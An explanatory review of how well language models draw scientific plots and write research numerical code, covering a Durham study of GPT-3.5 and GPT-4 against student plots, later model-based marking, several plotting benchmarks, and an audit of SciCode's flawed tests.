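The plots come from Laboratory Skills and Electronics, a module for second- and third-year students of physics and natural sciences. Its ten-week Python part has eight assignments on topics such as numerical integration, differential equations and random walks. Students work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and figures. For each assignment they write short functions, which automatic tests mark, and then draw one to three plots, which a person marks.

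For the study, markers scored each of the 14 plots in the eight assignments out of 5, so a full submission could earn 70. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) describe the scale in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a later study of the same plots. A plot that is scientifically correct and clear, with sensible axes, units and labels, gets 5, and a blank or unreadable one gets 0. The 2024 paper mentions a specific marking scheme, but according to the later one the module has none for plots, so the marks probably relied a good deal on judgement.

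The team randomly picked 55 of the 103 students who agreed to take part. Fifty of their submissions formed the student group, and the other five supplied plots for a mixed group. The 50 AI submissions were split into five groups of ten. Four groups came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with the original instructions and with rewritten ones. The fifth was the mixed group, in which half of each submission's plots came from GPT-4 and half from students, so only 40 of the 50 were entirely AI work.

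All three markers had PhDs in physics and had taught computational physics. Each marked all 100 submissions, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the models received

The models couldn't use the notebooks directly, so the team converted them into Python scripts. For every AI group, the team supplied correct code for the functions that students had to write themselves. It also reformatted tables so the models could read them, deleted web links and submission rules, and marked where the plotting code should go.

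The rewritten versions gave more help. For example, the original notebook told students to define a function *f* such that f(x) ≡ x² cos(2x) and added that they would be integrating it. The team shortened this to a plain definition of the function. The team also explained each task, stated its aims and suggested ways to make the plot clearer.

A program then added the model's reply to the script, ran it and saved any figures. The model never saw an error message or its own plot. If stray text in the reply stopped the script, the program asked the model again. The program kept going until each group had ten complete submissions. The team also threw out blank figures.

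### The marks

| Who made the plots | Average mark | Average authorship rating (0 = definitely AI, 3 = definitely human) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 91.9% or 91.1% | 2.37 |
| GPT-4, rewritten instructions | 81.1% | 1.17 |
| Half students, half GPT-4 | 76.0% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4, original instructions | 71.9% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 48.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, original instructions | 30.9% | 0.03 |

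The paper gives the students' average as 91.9 percent in its abstract and 91.1 percent in its text. The later study reports it as 64.3 out of 70, which is 91.9 percent, so the abstract is probably right.

The choice of model affected scores more than the wording of the instructions did. With the original instructions, GPT-4 scored 41 points more than GPT-3.5, while rewriting the instructions added about 9 points for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-3.5.

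The submissions that mixed student and GPT-4 plots scored lower than either students or GPT-4 alone. If the GPT-4 half scored its usual 81 percent, the student half must have scored about 71 percent, some 20 points below the student average. Yeadon and colleagues think the five students who supplied those plots were weaker than most.

### What gave the AI away

After marking each submission, the markers guessed who had made it. When their guesses were reduced to "AI" or "human", with mixed work counted as AI, the three markers were right 85.3 percent of the time, scoring 89, 77 and 90 percent individually. They were best at recognising student work. Of the submissions they rated "definitely human", 92.1 percent came from students. In earlier research on physics essays, markers had done no better than chance.

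The AI plots often had small flaws, such as odd font sizes or text in strange positions. They also used Matplotlib's default colours, while students sometimes chose bold or garish ones.

Only some of these signs are faults. The markers gave no credit for unusual colours, and the default ones are readable. Misplaced text is more serious because it can cover the data. A student who sees a label on top of a curve can move it, but the models had to choose positions and font sizes without seeing the plot.

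### Finding the wrong root

The groups differed most on plot 10. The task was to compare how quickly three methods find the root, near x = 0.96, of

$$f(x) = x - \tanh(2x)$$

A root is a value of x at which the function equals zero. The three methods are Newton's method (also called Newton-Raphson), the secant method and bisection. Newton's method starts from a guess, follows the tangent to the curve down to zero and uses that point as the next guess:

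$$x_{\text{next}} = x - \frac{f(x)}{f'(x)}$$

The secant method replaces the slope f′(x) with an estimate from the last two guesses. Bisection starts with two points where f has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the interval between them, keeping the half that contains the change of sign.

At x = 1.0, the function is 0.0360 and its slope is 0.8587, so Newton's method subtracts 0.0360/0.8587, or 0.0419, and reaches 0.9581. The root is 0.9575, and a second step comes within about a ten-millionth of it. Bisection between 0.5 and 1 needs about 22 halvings to guarantee the same accuracy, and a good plot makes that difference obvious.

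However, the function also equals zero at x = 0 and, by symmetry, at x = −0.9575. Newton's method can end at any of the three, depending on the first guess.

| First guess | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| 0.4 | −1.836 | −0.994 | −0.958 | −0.958 | −0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.260 | 0.141 | −0.017 | 0.000 | 0 |

This happens because, to the right of x = 0, the curve falls until x is about 0.44, then climbs and crosses the x-axis at 0.958. From any first guess between 0 and 0.44, the tangent slopes downward, so the first step moves away from the root the task asks for. Bisection can also find the wrong root, because if it starts from −2 and 2, its first midpoint is 0, which is already a root.

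Anyone who has seen the curve can pick a sensible first guess. Durham University's lecture notes on these methods use the same equation and plot x and tanh(2x) on one graph, where they cross three times, before applying any of the methods. Yeadon and colleagues think students probably saw a plot of f in their notebook, while GPT-4 had only the code that defines it. With the original instructions, GPT-4 averaged 1.5 out of 5 on this plot.

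This explanation is plausible but unproven. The paper doesn't describe what GPT-4's ten plots showed, so some of the lost marks could have been for other faults. GPT-4 also averaged 4.07 with the rewritten instructions, which also had no picture, so better wording seems to have been enough.

A program that finds the wrong root here still solves the equation, so a unit test that only checks whether f is zero would pass it. The plot reveals the mistake only if the program measures its error against the correct root, 0.9575, in which case the error levels off near 0.96 instead of shrinking. If the program measures the error against its own final answer, the plot shows smooth convergence to the wrong root.

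The groups differed least on plot 4, which shows the paths of a cannonball fired at different angles. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that this early task was easy for everyone. But the six groups averaged 3.44 out of 5 on it, and their average over all 14 plots works out at about 3.34, so it was hardly easier than the rest.

### Was the comparison fair?

The AI had an advantage because it was given correct preparatory code, whereas a student's mistake in an integration function could carry over into the plot. The advantage was probably small, because the course's automatic tests catch many such mistakes before students submit.

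Discarding failed runs also favoured the AI. The marks cover only the attempts that produced a figure, and the paper doesn't say how many failed. If one attempt in five had failed and scored zero, GPT-4's best average would have been about 65 percent instead of 81. The failures matter less to someone using the model directly, who would notice a crash or a blank figure and ask again. *Beyond Generating Code* (2023), which had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the homework of a data visualization course, stopped retrying after 30 failed attempts.

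The rewritten instructions also helped the AI, because their writers knew the assignments and included advice on clearer plots. The 71.9 percent score is a better estimate of what a student would have got by pasting in the assignment, though even that version had the preparatory code filled in.

Yeadon and colleagues couldn't rule out that students had used AI themselves, although the course forbade it. They are not very worried, because the student marks were clearly higher than GPT-4's. That is a good reason to doubt that many students handed in unedited AI plots, which would have lowered the student average and made the students' lead look smaller. But some students may have started from an AI draft and repaired it, which would have raised the average and made the lead look larger than it would be for unaided students.

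The AI was also at a disadvantage because students could look at a plot and redo it, whereas the models had only one attempt. Although the marking was blinded, the markers were the paper's three authors, who could usually tell which work was AI-made. This may have led them to mark the AI's plots more severely, though nothing in the results shows that it did.

The students' lead over GPT-4 working alone was probably real, and it would have been larger if GPT-4 had received no extra help and its failures had been counted. The study is much weaker evidence about how a person working with GPT-4 would do, because that person could look at each figure and ask for changes.

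### Newer models mark the same plots

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues later had newer models mark the same 1,400 plots. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the three models in their study that accepted images. Each model received the plot, the 0-to-5 scale and the notebook up to the start of the plotting code. The models therefore had more context than the human markers, who had seen only the finished submissions.

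| Model | Average difference from the human mark, out of 70 | Rank correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.2 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.1 | 0.84 |

The human markers differed by 2.42 to 5.15 marks on average, depending on the pair. Gemini's marks were therefore about as close to the human marks as one physicist's were to another's, and the other two models' marks were further off. GPT-5.2's typical error was almost as large as the 7.6-mark gap between the students and the best GPT-4 group, so its mark for a single submission could not reliably show which of those two groups the work came from.

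The rank correlations show that the models put the work in nearly the same order as the physicists did. The wide range of scores, from GPT-3.5's 31 percent to the students' 92 percent, made this easier. Ranking fifty good student submissions would be harder, and the models' errors were larger on student plots than on AI ones. The models also bunched their marks towards the middle and marked the worst plots too high.

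Having people check only the plots on which the models disagree was no better than having them check a random selection. This way of saving time worked well for short physics questions with one correct answer.

The study didn't test whether the models would catch a neat plot of the wrong root, but its results on short numerical questions give some reason to doubt that they would. Without a solution to compare with, all five models in that part of the study gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers, for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, left out the pressure of the air above the water. It gave about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million, but it had the right units and looked reasonable. The models also marked the plots without a solution. Better marking would also matter outside teaching, since some plotting benchmarks rely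 on automatic scoring of figures.

### No repeat with newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Durham test with 2025 or 2026 models writing the code. The later study only marked plots that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the students had already made. The 81.1 percent score comes from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote each script in one pass, so it is a poor estimate of what a current agent would score.

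The closest recent evidence is *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on written university problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The researchers marked three answers to each question by hand. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had near-perfect scores, and newer models could also read the questions' diagrams. Both abilities should help with a task like plot 10, but the models did not have to write code or draw figures.

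Other recent claims are broader and less precise. In August 2026, The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* described an MIT committee's finding that AI produces credible solutions to essays, proofs and coding assignments. Europhysics News (2026) advises universities to move away from take-home work such as scientific coding challenges, which AI "can generate in seconds". Neither claim shows how a physicist would mark the plots, because a credible solution generated in seconds can still find the wrong root.

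Anyone repeating the study would also have trouble finding a comparison group of students who didn't use AI. Durham University's course outline for 2025–26 now allows some uses of generative AI, such as asking how to make a particular kind of plot, but not using it to write all the code for the numerical methods. Students must state how they used it. A new comparison would need volunteers who agreed to work without AI or a supervised room.

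## Can current models draw a correct scientific figure?

Current models usually write plotting code that runs, and the best can copy an ordinary Python chart quite closely. They do worse when they work from real data. On a 2026 benchmark of complicated charts, the best model scored about half the available marks. On a 2025 benchmark of astronomy plots, the best model drew about one in six plots without an error.

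These scores depend heavily on how each benchmark grades a figure. Three physicists graded the Durham plots by hand, but that is too slow for thousands of figures, so benchmark makers use automatic methods. Each method misses some kinds of error.

### A wrong figure that looks right

A unit test can check that a standard deviation comes out as 2, but a plot can be correct without matching a reference figure. A correct plot may use different symbols, colours or axis ranges, according to *AstroVisBench*, a benchmark of astronomy plots (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025). *SciVisAgentBench*, a benchmark of scientific visualisation (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), adds that judging a figure often takes knowledge of the field.

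A figure can also look right but show the wrong numbers. In an invented example, a detector records 10,000 particles with energies of at least 1 GeV (a unit of energy), and a physicist wants to plot the number of particles per GeV at each energy. The program first sorts the particles into energy ranges.

| Energy range (GeV) | Particles | Width of range (GeV) | Particles per GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
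| 1 to 10 | 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 900 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 0.001 |

The physicist wants the last column, which divides each count by the width of its range, because a wide range collects more particles just by being wide. A model could easily write this instead:

```python
edges = np.logspace(0, 4, 5)              # 1, 10, 100, 1000, 10000 GeV
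counts, _ = np.histogram(energy, edges)
middle = np.sqrt(edges[:-1] * edges[1:])  # one point per range
plt.loglog(middle, counts, "o")           # should be counts / np.diff(edges)
plt.xlabel("Energy (GeV)")
plt.ylabel("Particles per GeV")
```

The program runs, but it plots the raw counts under the label "Particles per GeV". On logarithmic axes, the four points lie on a straight falling line, which is what the physicist expects. The correct points also lie on a straight line, but they fall by a factor of 100, not 10, for each tenfold increase in energy. A reader of the wrong plot would think high-energy particles were far more common than they are. The last point is at 9 particles per GeV across a range 9,000 GeV wide, which would mean 81,000 particles in that range alone, although the experiment recorded only 10,000 in total.

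Matplotlib fits the axes to the data, so the four points appear in the same places in both versions of the figure. Only the ticks and numbers on the vertical axis differ.

### How benchmarks score a figure

The simplest check is whether the program runs, and the particle program does. In *VisCoder*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write plotting code. They noticed that an existing benchmark counted a task as a success whenever an image appeared, even if it showed only bare axes. They added the share of programs that finish without an error, but that doesn't measure what the figure shows either.

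A test can also inspect the figure's parts inside the program, as DS-1000 did when it checked for grid lines. In the particle plot, such a test would find logarithmic axes, four points and the right labels, but it would miss the mistake unless it also compared the plotted values with the correct ones. Someone would have to work out those values first, and a strict comparison would reject a correct plot in different units, such as particles per TeV. These tests also tend to miss overlapping labels.

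Pixel methods compare the finished image with a reference image. A common one is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the two images one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here x and y are the same window in the two images, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

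The wrong particle plot would score close to 1, because it matches the correct one nearly everywhere. A correct plot with its legend in a different corner would lose points. White space also raises the score. If 60 percent of the windows are plain white in both images, the average is about 0.6 even if the rest score zero.

Many recent benchmarks use a vision model, a language model that accepts images, to compare the two figures and give a score. It could catch the particle mistake by reading the numbers on the vertical axis, but it could also overlook them. Joseph and colleagues compared several such judges with five professional astronomers on 30 plotting tasks. The scores from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the astronomers' average, while the astronomers' scores had a correlation of 0.69 with one another's. The higher correlation doesn't show that the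 model is a better judge than an astronomer, because an average of five opinions is steadier than any one of them.

In *RealChart2Code*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a panel of vision models for grading. The panel's marks agreed well with those of human experts (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they warn that it may miss small overlaps and slight differences in colour.

### Plots from written instructions

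*DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems built from code on GitHub, covering ten Python libraries. The plotting libraries were the hardest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of some of these models solved in one attempt.

| Model | Matplotlib | Seaborn | PyTorch | All ten libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
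| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.0% | 52.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.5% | 3.2% | 43.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion parameters | 11.1% | 4.8% | 42.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.3% | 0.0% | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 3.8% | 6.0% | 20.5% | 7.4% |

Codex scored 57.0 percent on DS-1000's Matplotlib problems, its best result for any library in that benchmark. The difference from DSCodeBench probably comes from the tasks and the marking, since newer models are unlikely to be worse at plotting. DS-1000's plotting instructions averaged 21 words, and a plot could pass if it had the few features they mentioned. DSCodeBench's Matplotlib descriptions average about 450 words and its reference programs about 20 lines. By default, DSCodeBench runs each program on 200 generated inputs, and the whole image must score above 0.5 on SSIM every time.

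The benchmark seems to measure more than plotting skill. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on Matplotlib than the much stronger GPT-4o, and the larger Qwen model solved almost no plotting problems, although the smaller one solved a few. A single formatting detail, such as the wrong image size, could make nearly all of a model's plots fail. Ouyang and colleagues link the low scores partly to the similarity threshold.

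GPT-4o looks much better in the VisCoder study. Ni, Nie and colleagues tested it on PandasPlotBench, which has 175 plotting tasks, each tried in three libraries. The model received a written instruction and a preview of a data table. If its program failed, the researchers sent back the error message, up to three times.

| Library | Programs that ran at first | Programs that ran after repairs | Plots that matched the instruction | Plots that closely resembled the reference |
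|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | 94.9% | 99.4% | 96% | 69% |
| Seaborn | 83.4% | 92.6% | 86% | 63% |
| Plotly | 77.7% | 97.7% | 83% | 61% |

The last two columns show the share of plots that scored at least 75 out of 100 after repairs. GPT-4o itself was the judge and may have favoured its own work. Nearly every Matplotlib program eventually ran, but about three in ten of the plots did not closely resemble the reference, though some of those may have been valid alternatives.

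Three-dimensional figures are harder because the software is more specialised. *ChatVis* (Peterka, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of the same name that writes scripts for ParaView, a program for visualising simulations and other three-dimensional data. The assistant uses GPT-4o to split a request into operations, such as loading data or colouring a surface. It looks up each operation in a database of ParaView code and documentation, adds the results to the prompt and has the model write a script. If the script fails, the assistant sends the error message back to the model.

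On 20 tasks, 95 percent of ChatVis's scripts ran, compared with 50 percent for o1-pro, the best model without the assistant. The o1-pro script printed in the paper calls several ParaView functions that don't exist. When Peterka and colleagues switched off the database but kept the error messages, ChatVis's rate fell to 70 percent. With shorter, less detailed requests, the rate was 75 percent.

Ten of the 20 tasks came from ParaView's own tests, so the database may have contained code similar to some of the answers. That is less likely for two tasks from climate and materials research, where ChatVis produced good images and no unaided model produced a script that ran.

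A pixel score can also miss a difference in the colour scale. ChatVis's climate figure, which shows ocean currents coloured by speed, had an SSIM of 0.99, but its scale ran from 0 to 0.34 while the reference's ran from 0 to 0.46. The two scripts drew the currents and the arrows on them in different orders, and the last thing drawn set the scale. The request hadn't specified an order, so Peterka and colleagues consider both versions correct. Even so, a reader who matched the strongest colour to the scale would get a speed about a third higher from the reference than from ChatVis's figure.

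### Copying a picture

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model can write code that reproduces a finished figure it is given. This ability is useful to someone who has lost the code for a figure or wants to change one from another source.

*PlotGen-Bench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 710 plots of 30 types, drawn with five Python libraries. GPT-5 did best on still images, with 79.7 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 74.1. GPT-5 scored only 45.2 on animated plots. The judge was GPT-4o, which was also one of the tested models and scored 67.7. Models also did much worse when they had to convert a chart to another type, such as a bar chart to a line chart, while keeping the same data.

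RealChart2Code has more complicated charts than ChartMimic, an earlier benchmark, and most of them combine several panels or types of plot. The judges give each chart 0, 1 or 2 on eight criteria, including layout, axes, colour and data, so the maximum appears to be 16. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at copying a chart from the picture alone, with 9.0. It had scored 96.0 out of 100 on ChartMimic.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can correct a faulty chart when a user points out the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on these tasks, at 9.4. Models often made the requested change but broke something that had been correct, a failure Zhang and colleagues call "regressive editing". A scientist who asks for a new axis label may therefore need to check the whole figure again.

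The newest results come from FigCodeBench, a set of 6,194 figures in four programming languages. *From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 24 models could write programs that reproduce the figures. Three vision models marked each copy out of 100, and a program that failed to run scored zero. The table shows the best model for each language. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, is the average mark for the programs that ran.

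| Language | Best model | Average mark | Programs that ran | Average mark if it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 93.6% | 89 |
| Matlab | Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 75.0 | 88.3% | 85 |
| R | Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 73.0 | 93.8% | 78 |
| LaTeX | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 64.7% | 81 |

The LaTeX score is low mainly because a third of the programs failed. An agent would detect those failures and could try to repair them, so its score might be much higher. The LaTeX figures are flowcharts and other diagrams, so the Python, Matlab and R scores are more relevant to plotting data.

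GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, scored 79.7 in Python but 38.0 in Matlab, where fewer than half of its programs ran. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the most reliable Python code, with 99.3 percent of its programs running. The judges' marks for it average 79.2, almost the same as GPT-5.4's score, but its SSIM was lower (0.583 against 0.628). The paper prints the average as 76.2, which doesn't match the three marks it lists.

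The 24 models don't include those that Codex and Copilot added in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. FigCodeBench also replaces data files with simulated data so that every program can run by itself. A model can therefore get a high mark without reading a real dataset.

### Drawing a figure from data

A scientist usually starts with data and a question, before any figure exists. Benchmarks that start from data are harder to build. *PaperBanana* (2026), a project on automatic illustration for research papers, notes that papers rarely include the raw data behind their plots, so it had to recover data from the plotting code in ChartMimic.

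RealChart2Code measures how much harder real data makes the task. It uses 1,016 charts designed from public datasets on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The datasets have about 860 million rows in total. Each model tried every chart twice, once from the picture alone and once with the picture and the data files.

| Model | Score, picture only | Score, picture and data | Programs that ran, picture only | Programs that ran, picture and data |
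|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0 | 6.7 | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 85.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 71.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2 | 4.8 | 63.2% | 57.6% |

All five models did worse when given the data, although they had more information. Crashes explain roughly two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's drop, since a failed program scores zero. Stricter marking may explain some of the rest, because when a model had the data, the benchmark compared its data handling with the reference program's instead of having a vision model judge whether the data looked right. The strongest models' remaining failures were mostly errors in matching data to the chart, such as putting a series on the wrong axis. Such errors produce a neat figure with the wrong content, like the particle plot.

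Even with the data, these models still had a picture to aim for. AstroVisBench provides no picture, which is closer to a scientist's situation. Its 864 tasks come from 110 notebooks that two astronomy organisations published as tutorials and examples. Half the tasks involve preparing the data, and the other half drawing the plot. The model is given the notebook's earlier code and a request worded as an astronomer might put it, without step-by-step instructions.

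For the preparation tasks, the benchmark compares the values the plot will depend on with the correct ones. This would reveal the particle mistake if the error in dividing by the widths occurred before the plotting step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs crashed least often, in 30.8 percent of these tasks, but those that ran produced only about 60 percent of the correct values. OpenAI's o3-mini crashed more often, in 51.4 percent, but got about 69 percent of the values right.

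For the plotting tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each figure against the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best:

| Result | Share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's plotting tasks |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.7% |
| Minor error | 25.9% |
| Major error | 28.5% |
| The program crashed | 20.1% |
| The program didn't produce exactly one plot | 9.3% |

The other seven models drew between 8.2 and 10.4 percent of the plots without an error. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

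The astronomers who reviewed a sample of the plots often found that the models had ignored astronomical conventions. For example, astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number means a brighter object, so they usually flip that axis to put the brightest stars at the top. If the axis is not flipped, the data are still right, but an astronomer can easily misread the plot. Other plots had an unsuitable axis scale, cut off part of the data or failed to bring out faint features in an image. Joseph and colleagues attribute some of these faults to the models being unable to look at a plot and adjust it. A current agent may be able to do this, but it must also have learned the conventions.

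The way data is stored can also cause errors. Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025), in *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, tested open models on 84 scientific data files, including NASA satellite observations and MRI scans. Many of these files store their data in nested folders, so a model asked to plot "the temperature data" has to guess where in the file the temperatures are.

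The team counted programs that ran but gave wrong or incomplete results separately from programs that crashed. An execution rate alone doesn't show how many programs ran but gave wrong results. Few programs were correct without human help. Adding the exact location of the data to the request, supplying relevant code examples and sending back error messages all helped, but many programs still failed.

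SciVisAgentBench extends this kind of testing to agents. Specialists in fields such as medical imaging, fluid flow and molecular structure wrote its 108 tasks, which run in programs that scientists use, including ParaView. It combines a vision model's scores with pixel comparisons and task-specific checks, so one method may catch an error that another misses. Ai and colleagues wanted repeatable results, so they left out open-ended exploration and tasks with several valid solutions. A high score would show that an agent can produce a figure an expert has already specified, but not that it can choose a suitable figure for a new dataset.

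## Can current models write the numerical code of a research problem?

The best models of mid-2026 can write nearly all the numerical code in SciCode, the best-known test of this skill, if each problem comes with an expert's notes on the science. On a revised version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.3 percent of the individual steps and 92.2 percent of the whole problems. It scored only 58.2 and 23.4 percent on the original version, largely because that version rejected correct programs. Without the notes, strong models fail between a third and a half of the problems.

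### How SciCode works

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from 16 fields, including optics, quantum chemistry and ecology, based on scripts that scientists wrote for their own research. Scientists rarely publish such scripts, so models were less likely to have trained on them. The problems are divided into a total of 338 successive steps. For each step, the model receives a description and the first line of a function and writes the rest. Later steps can call that function. Tests compare the results with stored numerical answers, and a problem counts as solved only if every step passes.

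One problem is to simulate the Ising model, which treats a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. The program's nine functions have to find a spin's neighbours, calculate the energy and the magnetisation, decide when a spin should flip, run the simulation at many temperatures and find the temperature at which the magnetism disappears. The exact theoretical value is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in the Ising model's units, so the final result can be checked independently. A language model must get all nine functions right to earn any credit for the problem.

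A problem counts as solved only if every step is correct, which makes a moderate error rate per step look severe. The 65 problems used for testing have 4.4 steps on average. If a model gets 60 percent of steps right and its errors are independent, it completes a four-step problem only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴).

SciCode can also give the model background notes, written by a scientist, that explain the formulas and methods a step needs. Tian and colleagues consider the setting without notes more realistic. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It solved 26.0 percent of the steps and 3 of the 65 problems (4.6 percent) without notes, and 35.4 percent of the steps and 8 problems (12.3 percent) with them. GPT-4o solved one problem without notes and six with them.

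A year later the scores had barely moved. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on several benchmarks, reports that GPT-5 solved 6.2 percent of the problems with tools. OpenAI's o3 solved 4.6 percent without tools and 9.2 percent with them, while o4-mini at its low setting solved 9.2 percent without tools and 4.6 percent with them. Each difference is only three problems out of 65, so these results don't show whether tools helped or hurt.

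By July 2026 the best models were solving about 60 percent of the steps and seemed to have stopped improving. On Artificial Analysis's public ranking, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 scored 59, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56. Either the models all still had about the same difficulty with research code, or something in the test was limiting their scores.

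### What the audit found

*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, August 2026) is an audit of all 65 SciCode test problems. One expert reworked each problem, ran its reference solution against its own tests and recorded every fault. A second expert then tried to refute each finding and each repair. The team found 263 defects. They counted one problem, about focusing a laser beam, as a single defect and dropped it because its description did not determine a single answer. They repaired the other 262 defects and released the remaining 64 problems as SciCode-Verified.

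Of the 262, 192 could cause the test to reject a correct program, 8 made a test too easy to pass, and 62 were harmless. The 192 affected 58 of the 64 problems. Most needed specialist knowledge to spot, which helps explain how they got past the original reviewers, who included at least two scientists from the relevant field for each problem.

The table shows the 177 defects that needed scientific judgement. The other 85 were clerical, such as missing words or a function signature missing its parameters.

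| Kind of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem left a choice open, but the test accepted only one option | 77 | The sign of a row in a matrix (explained below) |
| A wrong formula, sign or stored answer | 33 | An energy formula that forgot to divide by the volume |
| The test required one particular sequence of random numbers | 22 | The exact grid of spins after a simulation |
| The test could not separate right from wrong programs | 14 | Test inputs of zero, which made the physics drop out |
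| The tolerance was too tight | 13 | Agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, where rounding alone causes larger differences |
| The problem contradicted its stored answer | 9 | A filter that should exclude its boundary, but didn't |
| No standard method could reproduce the stored answer | 9 | A laser beam passing through lenses |

The Ising problem alone had ten defects. In one step, the program works out whether to flip a spin. The usual rule, called the Metropolis rule, flips it with probability

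$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\Delta E/T}\right)$$

where ΔE is the change in energy and T is the temperature. A flip that lowers the energy by 4 at T = 1 gives e⁴ = 54.6, which the rule caps at 1. The stored answer was 54.5982, so a program that returned a proper probability failed. Both versions would run the same simulation, because a program flips the spin whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is smaller than p, and every such number is smaller than either value.

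Another Ising test compared the whole grid with a stored one after the program had considered every spin once. A correct program that visited the spins in a different order would use the random numbers differently and get a different grid. Hu and colleagues replaced several such tests with checks on the physics. For example, the computed temperature at which magnetism disappears must now be within 0.2 of 2.269.

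In another problem, a more accurate answer could be marked wrong. The program had to find the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, whose lowest level is exactly 1 in the problem's units. The stored answer was about 1.0289, because the reference program tried energies on a coarse grid and kept the first one past the true level. A program that refined its estimate to 1 would fail. Hu and colleagues list this as an unstated convention, since the problem didn't specify that the program should stop early.

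### An unstated sign

The largest group of defects involves choices such as whether to divide by n or n − 1 when computing a standard deviation. In some cases, the choice makes no difference to the science. For example, one SciCode problem asks for the QR factorisation of a matrix A, which writes A as a product QR. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal.

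The Householder method builds R by applying a series of reflections to A, each of which clears the entries below the diagonal in one column. For a small invented example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

the first reflection turns the first column into (−5, 0) and the second into (−2.2, 0.4). The lower left entry is now zero, so the job is finished:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} -5 & -2.2 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

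Some versions of the method apply one more reflection, to the last column, for consistency. That column has nothing left to clear, so the reflection only changes the sign of the last diagonal entry of R, from 0.4 to −0.4, and of the last column of Q, from (−0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.6). The product QR equals A in both cases.

SciCode's instructions for a QR factorization didn't specify whether to apply the last reflection, but the stored answer was computed with it. A program that skipped it failed one test because it returned +1.498 where the stored answer was −1.498. A fairer test would have multiplied Q by R and compared the result with the original matrix A. Hu and colleagues instead stated which convention to use.

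### Scores after the repairs

Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on the original and repaired versions, giving them the background notes and one attempt per step. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, repaired | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
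| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
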